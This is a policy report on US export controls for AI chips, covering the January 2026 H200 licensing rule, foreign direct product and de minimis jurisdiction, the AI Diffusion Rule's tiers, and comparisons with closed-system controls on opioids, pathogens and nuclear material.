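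Under thresholds set in October 2023, a data-centre chip needs a licence for China if its TPP is at least 4,800. It also needs one if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density, the TPP divided by the area of the processor in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. The density test stops a buyer from assembling a powerful system out of many small, efficient chips that each stay under the main limit. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres and a density of about 19, so it exceeds both limits. Lighter rules apply to weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400 for most designs.

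Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with a low TPP of 2,368. The chip is slow at training, but its memory is faster than the H100's. BIS did not measure memory speed, which matters most when a model is answering users. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 anyway, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes a second) | US policy on sales to China after January 2026 |
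|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 3,350 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumed denial |

### The computer thresholds of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computers by speed before. In the 1990s it measured their speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS) and required licences above a limit that depended on the destination. From January 1996, civilian buyers in China or Russia could get computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. The government raised this limit to 12,300 in 1999, to 20,000 and then 28,000 in 2000, to 85,000 in January 2001, and to 190,000 a year later. That is a 27-fold increase in six years, or a doubling every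 15 months.

The government raised the limits because ordinary computers kept reaching them. In 1999 Apple advertised that the government had classified its new desktop, the Power Mac G4, as a weapon. Buyers could also exceed the limit for a single machine by linking many permitted ones into a cluster. By the end, the controls took a lot of licensing work but denied no one much computing power.

The performance measure became outdated along with the limits. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains why it was replaced. The old formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly for video and sound. This could overstate a machine's scientific power by as much as a factor of two, while arguably understating the power of the specialised supercomputers that mattered more for security.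 The new formula was built around scientific computing, but modern AI runs on short-number calculations, so in 2022 BIS had to adopt a formula that counts them fully again.

The 4,800 threshold has already caught a consumer product, as an earlier limit caught the Power Mac. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, has a TPP of about 5,285, so Nvidia had to make a slower version for Chinese gamers. BIS has not changed the threshold, which makes the control stricter each year relative to the best chips on sale. The US government has never quite chosen between keeping China a fixed distance behind, which would mean raising the limit as chips improve, and keeping a particular dangerous capability out of reach, which would mean lowering it.

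### The H200 rule of January 2026

In December 2025 President Trump said that the United States would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200 in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials used to presume they would refuse a licence for such chips. They now consider each application on its merits if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes a second. AMD's MI325X is just inside both limits. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, are well outside them.

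The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, so Nvidia cannot design another H20 to fit. The seller has to certify several more things:

- Exports to China will not delay any American order or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- Shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States.
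- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested samples from each shipment there.
- The buyer will secure the site, check its own customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely.

Applicants must also list any remote users from China and seven other countries. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, a buyer that rents out its computing power may not pass on weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the licence, unless BIS agrees. These conditions bind the maker, the laboratory, the owner and the remote user, so this relaxation is one of the most extensive supply-chain controls that BIS has written. It is unclear whether anyone can check what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

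TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but the new policy covers only exports from the United States, and officials still apply a presumption of denial to shipments from anywhere else. The chips therefore have to enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, before they can go to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which probably explains why the chips are routed through the United States and taxed as imports.

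When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The idea is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software will be slower to move to Huawei's.

### What BIS licensed and what arrived

Licensing records are normally confidential. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) made some public on November 19. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, about a quarter. The committee says some of Nvidia's requests relied on possible smuggling fronts as intermediaries.

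AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025. The approved sales included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon lists all four companies as linked to the Chinese military. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who favours strict controls, called it "astonishing" that such companies accounted for over 30% of the chips "sent to China". That share is correct for the chips approved, but most of them had not been sent.

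In May 2026, Reuters found that no H200s had arrived in China. In July, Kessler told Congress that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). By then the obstacle was Beijing's requirement for import licences. According to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026), Beijing let the first deliveries through in August, but most of each buyer's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

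By November several large Chinese internet companies had about 10,000 H200 chips each. Around 600,000 more were stored in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips had already passed the US checks.

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is about 80,000 chips, which is hard to reconcile with 600,000 in storage unless Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or had not yet recorded them. On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, announced that the company had stopped shipping the chips but gave no reason.

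### Stricter controls before Congress

Congress is moving to put chip controls into law, where a president cannot relax them alone. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, Senator Tim Scott agreed to attach three of the chip-control bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last committee chairman whose consent the bills needed. Congress has passed the defence bill every year for more than half a century.

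The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would make companies track chips they ship abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking tools by ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Negotiators softened the MATCH Act so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned from doing so as in an earlier draft. China will provide about 20% of ASML's revenue this year, and Chinese factories already own many of its DUV machines, so the servicing rule may matter more than the limits on new sales for the next few years.

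A senior House Republican released the full text of the defence bill on December 8, and the House could vote within days. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) cites McGuire as saying that the bill would still stop exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips.

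### The effect on Chinese chips

Chinese factories make far fewer AI chips than Nvidia sells, and their chips are less powerful. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of an H100's and a third of a B200's. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that Huawei's total output would provide about 5% as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2025 and 4% in 2026, which would mean Huawei is falling further behind even though its production is growing quickly.

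If the 879,000 chips that BIS licensed in six months were all H200s, they would provide nearly twice the computing power of Huawei's planned 910C output for all of 2026. Still, Beijing turned most of them away. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News (*Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026) that the Chinese government would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

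It is hard to say how much of the shortfall comes from controls, because Chinese chipmaking was already years behind in 2022 and would probably have stayed behind for some time without them. The clearest effect is the lack of EUV machines. SMIC has been unable to buy one at any price, so it has had to produce each new generation of chips by pushing DUV machines further. TSMC, meanwhile, began mass production at the 2-nanometre level in late 2025. Memory is the other bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled foreign HBM before the December 2024 rules, and domestic makers have struggled to replace it.

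### The effect on Chinese models

The gap is much narrower in models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind. By contrast, in Epoch AI's 2025 count of known AI supercomputers worldwide, the United States had about 75% of the total computing power and China about 15%.

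One explanation is that Chinese developers have not had to rely on Chinese chips. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US government has never allowed into China. Export lawyer Dan Fisher-Owens suggests that the training may have taken place in data centres abroad, where renting the chips was legal until November 2026. Other developers got smuggled chips. So we can infer little from the seven months about what China could do if the controls held.

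Chinese laboratories have also become very good at using chips efficiently, and they can learn from American models and published research. A leading developer can produce a model close to the frontier by putting its best chips into one large training run. That leaves fewer chips for experiments and for serving customers, but a ranking of each country's best model wouldn't show this shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money.

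### Bought time or faster substitution?

Supporters of the controls argue that the gap in computing power will soon matter more. As AI takes over more of AI research, a country with several times as many chips can run several times as many automated researchers. They think even a lead of a few months is worth having if the United States uses it, for example to make its own systems safer.

Critics answer that controls brought customers to China's chip industry that it could not have won on merit. Before 2022, chipmakers such as SMIC had little reason to buy Chinese tools because American and Japanese ones worked better. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing was requiring chipmakers to use domestic equipment for at least half of any new capacity. It also reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype EUV machine, which had generated EUV light but not yet made a working chip.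 The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more likely.

Beijing would have wanted its own chips even without American controls, though. It set up its national chip fund in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority in its industrial plan the next year. The controls probably changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than that of the government, by making foreign suppliers look unreliable, and that change will be hard to reverse.

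Controls cost some exporters in the supply chain more than others. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November, argued for years that giving up the Chinese market would harm the United States. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November 2026 rule on remote access alone could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion. But Kress told investors that a backlog of orders for newer chips would make up for the loss, and while chips are scarce, Nvidia can replace most of the sales it loses in China with sales elsewhere.

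Equipment makers are more exposed in the long run, since a Chinese factory that has switched to Chinese tools may not switch back. At first, however, the controls increased their sales, because Chinese firms rushed to buy whatever was still legal. In 2024, Chinese firms spent almost $50 billion on chipmaking equipment, over 40% of the world total.

The H200 rule was the nearest thing to a test of these arguments, and both sides' predictions were wrong. Beijing rationed the chips, whereas critics of the controls had predicted that China would keep buying American chips if Washington allowed it, and supporters had predicted a large increase in China's computing power. Looser chip rules are therefore unlikely to slow China's move to its own suppliers now. Beijing's rationing also suggests that a ban on H200s would hurt China less than its shortage of chips implies, at least while its companies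 can find better ones abroad. The limits on equipment have worked better. Smugglers can carry AI chips in a suitcase, but an EUV machine weighs well over 100 tonnes and needs ASML's engineers to install it.

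## Legal reach over goods already abroad

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and other firms build them into servers in countries such as Mexico and Malaysia. Many of these chips never enter the United States, so a law covering only goods that leave American ports would miss them. The US government therefore claims authority over the goods themselves, wherever they are. Nuclear suppliers get similar control by asking the buyer's government for a promise, but the American rules apply whether or not that government agrees.

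### After the first sale

BIS's *Part 734*, which sets out what the EAR cover, keeps US-origin items under US rules wherever they are and however many times they change hands. Each new seller has to check whether the sale needs a licence.

Licence requirements can change after a sale. If BIS puts a company on the Entity List after it has bought American software, the supplier may need a licence to send the key that renews the subscription. Sending goods through a third country doesn't avoid the controls on their final destination, because BIS treats them as exports to that destination. Technology can also be re-exported without leaving the country it is in. For example, a Dutch firm that shows controlled American technology to a Chinese engineer in Eindhoven has generally re-exported it to China.

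BIS has no police powers abroad, but it can issue a denial order, which cuts a company off from American goods. This is a serious threat to a manufacturer that needs American parts, but a much weaker one to a small trader who can close one company and open another.

### The de minimis rule

Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product is subject to US export controls if its share of controlled US content exceeds a set limit. The limit is 25% for most destinations and 10% for a few heavily sanctioned ones, such as North Korea and Cuba. For some products the limit is zero, so any controlled US content makes them subject to the controls.

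Suppose a German firm sells an industrial scanner for $100,000, of which $30,000 is American parts. Under BIS's *De minimis Rules Guidelines*, only parts that would need a licence for the scanner's final destination count. If $18,000 worth would need one for China, the share is 18% and the firm can ship the scanner there without a BIS licence. Nearly all American goods need a licence for North Korea, so the share is 30%, three times the limit for that country.

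The zero tier includes some encryption technology, certain military goods, and many advanced chipmaking machines bound for China if they contain a controlled American chip. BIS also applies it to a certain type of lithography machine bound for an advanced chip factory, unless the country that first exported the machine has put it on its own control list. Japan did so in July 2023 and the Netherlands in September 2024.

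The November 2026 rule on data centres also has no minimum. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls this a "see-through" provision because a controlled American chip stays controlled when someone builds it into a foreign server.

### From US tool to foreign factory to foreign buyer

The de minimis rule applies only to foreign goods that contain American parts, so it doesn't reach a chip that has none but was made on American machines. The foreign direct product rule covers such chips. A direct product is something made directly with a technology or software, and the rule also covers the output of a factory that depends on equipment that is itself a direct product.

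Take an invented British company that designs an AI chip with a total processing performance of 8,000. TSMC makes it in Taiwan, and the British company sells it to a telecoms firm in Chile. No American company is involved in the sale. To find out whether US rules apply, the seller works through these steps:

1. The chip is not of US origin and contains no American parts, so neither of the simpler rules covers it.
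2. TSMC's factory uses etching and inspection machines that are themselves direct products of controlled US technology. One such machine is enough if it is essential to production, and testing equipment counts. It doesn't matter whether the machine's maker assembled it in California or Singapore.
3. The chip is above the performance threshold on the control list, so it is the kind of product the rule covers.
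4. The rule for advanced chips applies to goods going anywhere in the world, so the destination no longer excludes anything.

The chip is therefore under US jurisdiction, but not every sale needs a licence. A Chilean-owned buyer can get it for ordinary use without one, while a sale to a Chinese company's Chilean subsidiary or to a Malaysian telecoms firm needs one. US rules still apply after delivery. If the Chilean-owned firm later sells the chip to the Chinese subsidiary, that is an in-country transfer and also needs a licence.

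The British seller may not know which machines TSMC used, so BIS provides a model certificate that a supplier can sign to confirm a product's status. The certificate is optional, and BIS does not accept it as a substitute for the seller's other checks.

All these rules apply only when someone sends or hands over an item, so BIS had to write a separate licence requirement for data centres that rent out their chips.

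### How the rule grew

Lee and Nellis (2022), in *What is 'FDPR' and why is the U.S. using it*, trace the rule to 1959. For sixty years it covered mainly military goods and satellites and attracted little attention, but it then grew quickly.

| Date | Foreign-made goods covered | Destination or user |
|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | Designs from Huawei, and chips made to them | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
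| August 2020 | Most chips made with US tools or software, whoever designed them | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| February 2022 | Goods on the control list, and some others | Russia and Belarus |
| October 2022 | Advanced AI chips; goods for supercomputers | China |
| October 2023 | Advanced AI chips | Dozens more countries, and companies with headquarters in embargoed countries |
| December 2024 | Chipmaking equipment, including machines that contain a chip made with US tools | China and other embargoed countries |
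| January 2025 | Advanced AI chips | Anywhere |

The first Huawei version covered two kinds of goods. Fraser-Reid's *BIS Expands Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule With Regard to Huawei* illustrates them with semiconductor designs from Huawei's own subsidiaries and chipsets made to Huawei's specifications. Huawei could still buy finished chips designed by other companies, until BIS closed that gap three months later. The Russian version applied to whole countries instead of named firms. BIS published it within 24 hours of the invasion of Ukraine, according to the Export Compliance Training Institute's *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule*.

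The rule worked against Huawei, at least for a time. TSMC took no new orders from the company after May 2020 and stopped deliveries that September. Huawei's revenue fell by 29% in 2021, though part of the fall came from selling its Honor phone business. But in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a processor made by SMIC in China. The rule also applied to American firms. Seagate kept selling hard drives to Huawei after its two competitors had stopped, and in 2023 it agreed to pay a $300 million penalty.

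The 2024 version for equipment has the widest reach in theory. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority* points out that it treats any chip made with American machines as American. That includes practically every chip in the world, and a Dutch or Korean toolmaker can hardly build a machine without one.

In May 2025 BIS also applied the rule to Chinese chips. It announced that it presumed Huawei's Ascend 910 series to be under US jurisdiction and made in breach of US export controls, as the National Law Review's *Throwing Away the Toaster* recounts. In principle, a Malaysian company that buys an Ascend chip from Huawei could be breaking American law. The announcement probably serves mainly to frighten buyers in countries that want good relations with Washington, since BIS has little hold over a buyer in China.

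The November 2026 rule removed most of what BIS had added in January 2025 but kept worldwide jurisdiction over AI chips. When smugglers move to a new country, BIS therefore only has to add that country to the list of destinations that need a licence.

### Where the buyer's parent company sits

BIS uses a headquarters test to reach the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Since November 17, 2023, it has considered where the buyer and its ultimate parent company are headquartered, as well as where the chips are going. If either company is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, the sale needs a licence even if the chips will never enter China.

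In January 2025 BIS moved the headquarters test's requirement for its most powerful category of chips into a new worldwide licensing system. In May 2025, after a change of administration, it announced that it would not enforce the new system, which gave exporters reason to wonder whether the older requirement still applied. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, confirmed that the headquarters test still applied because it was older than the new system.

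The guidance didn't require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, note that BIS didn't define "bona fide" or give a date for further guidance. A company that had bought chips for a Chinese-owned data centre during the year when the rules were unclear could therefore keep running them for the time being, without knowing whether BIS would later treat the purchase as a violation.

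Sellers now have to trace a customer's ownership to the top, and the law firm Crowell & Moring advises them to look for the people who ultimately benefit as well as the registered parent. This test is harder to evade than a list of names, because a new subsidiary still has the same parent. But a company can move its headquarters. If Chinese founders set up a new parent company in Singapore and run the business from there, the seller has to judge whether the headquarters has really moved. BIS reduced this problem in November by requiring a licence for any chips going to Singapore, unless the buyer is American.

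### The three tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

The worldwide system that BIS abandoned was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published a week before it left office in January 2025. Chips are easy to move, so if a country outside the controls can buy any number of them, smugglers can buy them there. The rule would therefore have limited how many chips most countries could get.

It sorted countries into three tiers:

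- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, Britain, Germany and the Netherlands. Buyers with headquarters there could get chips with few restrictions.
- The middle tier was most of the world, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states. Each country had a default allowance of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
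- The bottom tier was China and the other D:5 countries, with Macau. BIS would presume to refuse their applications.

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count against a middle-tier country's allowance. Companies could also far exceed that allowance if they met security standards. A large American cloud company that met these standards could build data centres abroad without a licence for each one, but it had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

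The tiers offended governments that thought of themselves as American allies. They split the European Union's single market by putting Germany and France in the top tier and Poland and Portugal in the middle one. Nvidia campaigned against the rule, and critics warned that countries in the middle tier would turn to Huawei, though Huawei couldn't make enough AI chips for China, let alone for India and the Gulf.

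On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. According to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025), the department said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged diplomatic relations. BIS never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether the caps would have reduced smuggling.

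The announcement did not repeal the text, though, which stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, decided that the announcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. The decision made little practical difference, because the office can't force BIS to enforce anything. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally removed the tiers when it took effect on November 19.

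The replacement has no caps. It restores the earlier licence requirements for countries that raise security concerns and extends them to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller reports the shipments. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. The system is narrower than the three tiers but not necessarily more diplomatic, since it covers Thailand, a US treaty ally.

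### What allies can do themselves

An ally such as the Netherlands may share the United States' aim and still object when American law restricts what its companies can ship from its own territory. The ally also faces retaliation from China. In 2022 the Chinese ambassador to the Netherlands warned that China would not "just swallow" Dutch alignment with American controls.

The case for the American approach is that companies tend to find ways around controls imposed by one country. Japan tightened licensing of some chipmaking chemicals for South Korea in 2019. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis that found Japanese firms moved production to their Korean subsidiaries, which was possible because Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule.

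If allies controlled the same goods themselves, the United States would need its own rule less. CSIS compared their legal powers in early 2025.

| Power | United States | EU countries | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control goods that the multilateral groups have not listed | Yes | Yes, on grounds such as public security | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict exports to named foreign companies | Yes, widely | Only through sanctions | Yes, but more narrowly | Yes |
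| Control unlisted goods because of their use | Weapons, military uses and advanced chipmaking | Mainly weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses | Anything that may endanger its security or interests |
| Reach foreign-made goods abroad | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The European Union can't order its members to control chip equipment, but Article 9 of its dual-use regulation lets each of them do so. The Netherlands used that power in June 2023. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its export controls the same year under a 1949 law. Taiwan has since gone further than the table shows by putting Huawei and SMIC on its own list of restricted buyers in June 2025.

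CSIS concludes that missing legal powers explain only part of the gap, and that willingness and enforcement also matter. Japan and the Netherlands announced their plans in March 2023, but the Japanese controls began in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese firms used the delay to stock up. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022.

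The Dutch and Japanese controls did not match the American ones. They left Dutch and Japanese engineers free to support advanced Chinese factories, which Americans needed a licence to do. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in 2023 that Japanese and Dutch companies would still be able to sell China things their American competitors could not. The exemptions in the December 2024 rules let an ally's own law govern its companies, but only if the US government finds that law acceptable.

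### Designing out American parts

A rule that covers foreign products with American content gives foreign companies a reason to avoid that content. After the United States began to control commercial satellites as weapons in 1999, the French-Italian company Thales Alenia Space sold satellites that it advertised as free of controlled American parts, so that Chinese rockets could launch them. The company gave up the product line after American officials disputed that claim, but by then US satellite makers had complained for years about lost business. In 2014 the United States moved most commercial satellites back to the looser dual-use rules.

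Removing American content is harder for chipmakers than for satellite makers, because they would have to replace the machines in their factories rather than some components in their products. No advanced factory outside China is close to doing without Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. TSMC would also gain little from replacing their machines, since its biggest customers are American. The incentive to avoid American content is strongest for Chinese factories, which can't count on getting American machines, and for makers of simpler tools that have a real choice of supplier. If those companies succeed, the rule's reach will shrink, probably first for older chips.

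### China's version

China has adopted the same legal methods. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that build up the country's economic weapons, and some of them contain close copies of American powers. In October 2025 China announced rare-earth controls that reached goods made in other countries. Rare earths are metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many electronic parts, and China refines more than 90% of the world's supply.

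The October rules included counterparts to both American methods. A foreign product would have needed a Chinese licence if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of its value, or if its maker had used certain Chinese rare-earth technology. The 0.1% threshold is far stricter than the usual American 25%, although the United States has a zero threshold for some goods. China also planned to review applications case by case when the materials were for advanced chips or for AI with potential military uses.

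The American rules gave China a legal model, though not the idea of using rare earths as leverage, since it had already used them against Japan in 2010. The rules also make it awkward for Washington to argue that such reach is illegitimate. China's version would be hard to enforce because a magnet passes through many hands before it reaches a finished machine, and few manufacturers know where the metal in it came from.

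China suspended the October rules for a year after Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea. On November 9, 2026, it extended the pause to January 10, 2027, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) notes that exporters still need licences for seven other rare earths that China has controlled since April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets.

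The United States' suspension of its rule on firms at least half owned by listed entities ends on the same day. Unless the two governments extend the truce again, each will regain a control that applies well beyond its own borders.

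## Authorised handlers and customer checks

Jurisdiction over a chip is of little use unless somebody notices when it is about to go to the wrong buyer. Governments try to ensure this in two ways. In a closed system, only people the government has authorised may handle an item, and they may pass it only to one another, so buyers must prove that they are entitled to it. Otherwise, governments rely on sellers to check their customers, and anyone may buy unless the seller finds a reason to refuse. The seller often has little more to judge from than the buyer's own account.

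### Controlled drugs in the United States

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs that people may abuse into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, and Schedule II contains the most tightly controlled medicines, including morphine and oxycodone. Manufacturers, distributors, pharmacies, hospitals and prescribing doctors must all register with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA has about two million registrants, most of them doctors and other prescribers. Patients and couriers don't have to register.

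A pharmacy orders oxycodone tablets on a numbered form that shows its name, address and registration number. The distributor checks the registration and may ship only to the address on the form. Both companies keep a record for two years, and the distributor reports the sale to a DEA database called ARCOS. The pharmacy must take stock at least every two years and report any theft or significant loss. An investigator can therefore compare the distributor's books with the pharmacy's, much as the IAEA compares two nuclear plants' records of the same shipment.

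The DEA also limits production of the drugs in Schedules I and II. Every year it estimates the country's legitimate need for each drug, sets a total production quota and divides it among the manufacturers.

Distributors must run a system to spot suspicious orders, which the regulations describe as orders that are of unusual size or frequency or that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In 2017 a federal appeals court confirmed that a distributor must report such an order and then refuse to ship it unless an investigation dispels the suspicion.

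All these duties were in force when American drug companies shipped 76 billion oxycodone and hydrocodone pills between 2006 and 2012. Congressional investigators found that McKesson, one of the three largest distributors, had sent an average of 9,650 hydrocodone pills a day to one pharmacy in Kermit, West Virginia, a town of about 400 people. At that rate, the pharmacy received 36 times the monthly limit McKesson had set for its customers. In Colorado, according to the Justice Department, the company filled more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious.

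The DEA did little better. The Justice Department's inspector general reported in 2019 that the agency had let the oxycodone quota more than quadruple in the decade to 2013, while overdose deaths were rising, and had not cut it sharply until 2017. Its central database of suspicious orders held reports from only eight of some 1,400 manufacturers and distributors, because the others reported to field offices. The government had records of the oversupply as it happened, but hardly anyone used them. McKesson paid $13.25 million in 2008 to settle claims that it had failed to report suspicious orders, and $150 million in 2017 over similar conduct, neither a large sum for a company with revenue of nearly $200 billion a year.

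In 2018 Congress told the DEA to collect suspicious-order reports in one place and to allow for diversion when it sets opioid quotas. The three largest distributors agreed in 2022 to pay up to $21 billion over 18 years and to fund an independent clearing house that combines their sales data. The clearing house may matter more than the money, because a distributor that sees only its own sales can't tell that a pharmacy is buying just as much from two competitors.

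Tighter checks have also caused problems. Pharmacists complain that distributors now block ordinary orders without explaining why, which leaves some patients without medicines they need. A closed system also can't control goods supplied outside it. Opioid prescribing in the United States fell by more than half after 2011, but opioid deaths had more than tripled by 2022 because illegally made fentanyl replaced the pills.

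Much of that fentanyl reaches users as counterfeit tablets, so the law also covers tablet presses, but much less strictly. Anyone may own a press for a lawful purpose without registering with the DEA. The seller must identify the buyer, keep a record and report the sale to the DEA within 15 days, and importers must give notice 15 days ahead. In 2024 eBay agreed to pay $59 million to settle claims that it had let thousands of presses be sold on its site without these checks. A lighter rule makes sense for a machine that vitamin makers also use, but it works only if every seller, including online marketplaces, knows about it.

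### Pathogens, explosives and bugging devices

The US programme for dangerous pathogens is a much smaller closed system. In 1995 a man in Ohio bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier, and Congress responded with a law on transfers. Today the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers about 60 pathogens and toxins and roughly 230 registered institutions. The FBI vets each person who will have access. A laboratory needs approval before each transfer, and the recipient must report the arrival within two business days.

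The government can know every member because there are so few, but the system has still failed in two ways. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001 came from a scientist at an Army laboratory who was authorised to handle the material. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an Army site in Utah had for years been sending out live anthrax that its staff believed they had killed. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it. The controls did not cover dead samples, so they were not applied to live samples mistakenly described as dead. Since 2017 laboratories have had to validate their methods of killing samples and issue a certificate for each batch.

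The European Union could not control explosives precursors so tightly. People use some of them in cleaning, farming and hairdressing, and, as with the precursors of chemical weapons, civilian demand is too large for a government to approve every sale. A 2019 regulation, which has applied since February 2021, bars the general public from buying the most dangerous ones above set concentrations unless a member state issues a licence. Businesses can still buy them, but the seller asks for proof of identity, the buyer's trade and the intended use, and keeps the answers for 18 months. Each company that supplies a restricted chemical to another must tell it about the restriction, from manufacturer to wholesaler to shop. Sellers and online marketplaces must report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

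A US federal law makes it a crime to make, sell, advertise or possess a device whose design makes it "primarily useful" for secretly intercepting communications. It exempts communications companies acting in the normal course of business, and government agencies and their contractors. In 2014 the seller of StealthGenie, an app that secretly monitored other people's phones, pleaded guilty and paid a $500,000 fine. The design test keeps ordinary microphones and phones legal, even though they can also record conversations. AI chips have no comparable dividing line, because a hospital and a weapons laboratory can use the same chip.

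### Licences that nobody verified

A closed system depends on the checks behind its licences. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has used undercover investigators three times to test the checks for radioactive material. In 2007 an invented company got a licence in 28 days. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then tightened its procedures, including visits to unfamiliar applicants, but in 2016 investigators still got a licence in one of three attempts. In 2022 two suppliers agreed to ship material to companies that GAO had made up.

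Sellers of the two most dangerous categories of material must confirm a buyer's licence with the regulator that issued it. The 2022 test involved the next category down, where this check was not required, and GAO recommended extending the requirement to it. The check takes a seller a few minutes, and means the seller relies on the regulator, which has no reason to lie, instead of on a document from the buyer.

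### What a seller is expected to know

Most exports do not move within a closed system, so the law often depends on what the seller knew. Some US licence requirements apply whatever the seller believed, such as the one for advanced AI chips sent to China, but end-use controls generally require "knowledge". The EAR define this to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur, and they treat conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts as evidence of such awareness. A sales manager therefore gains no protection by telling staff not to ask where the servers are going.

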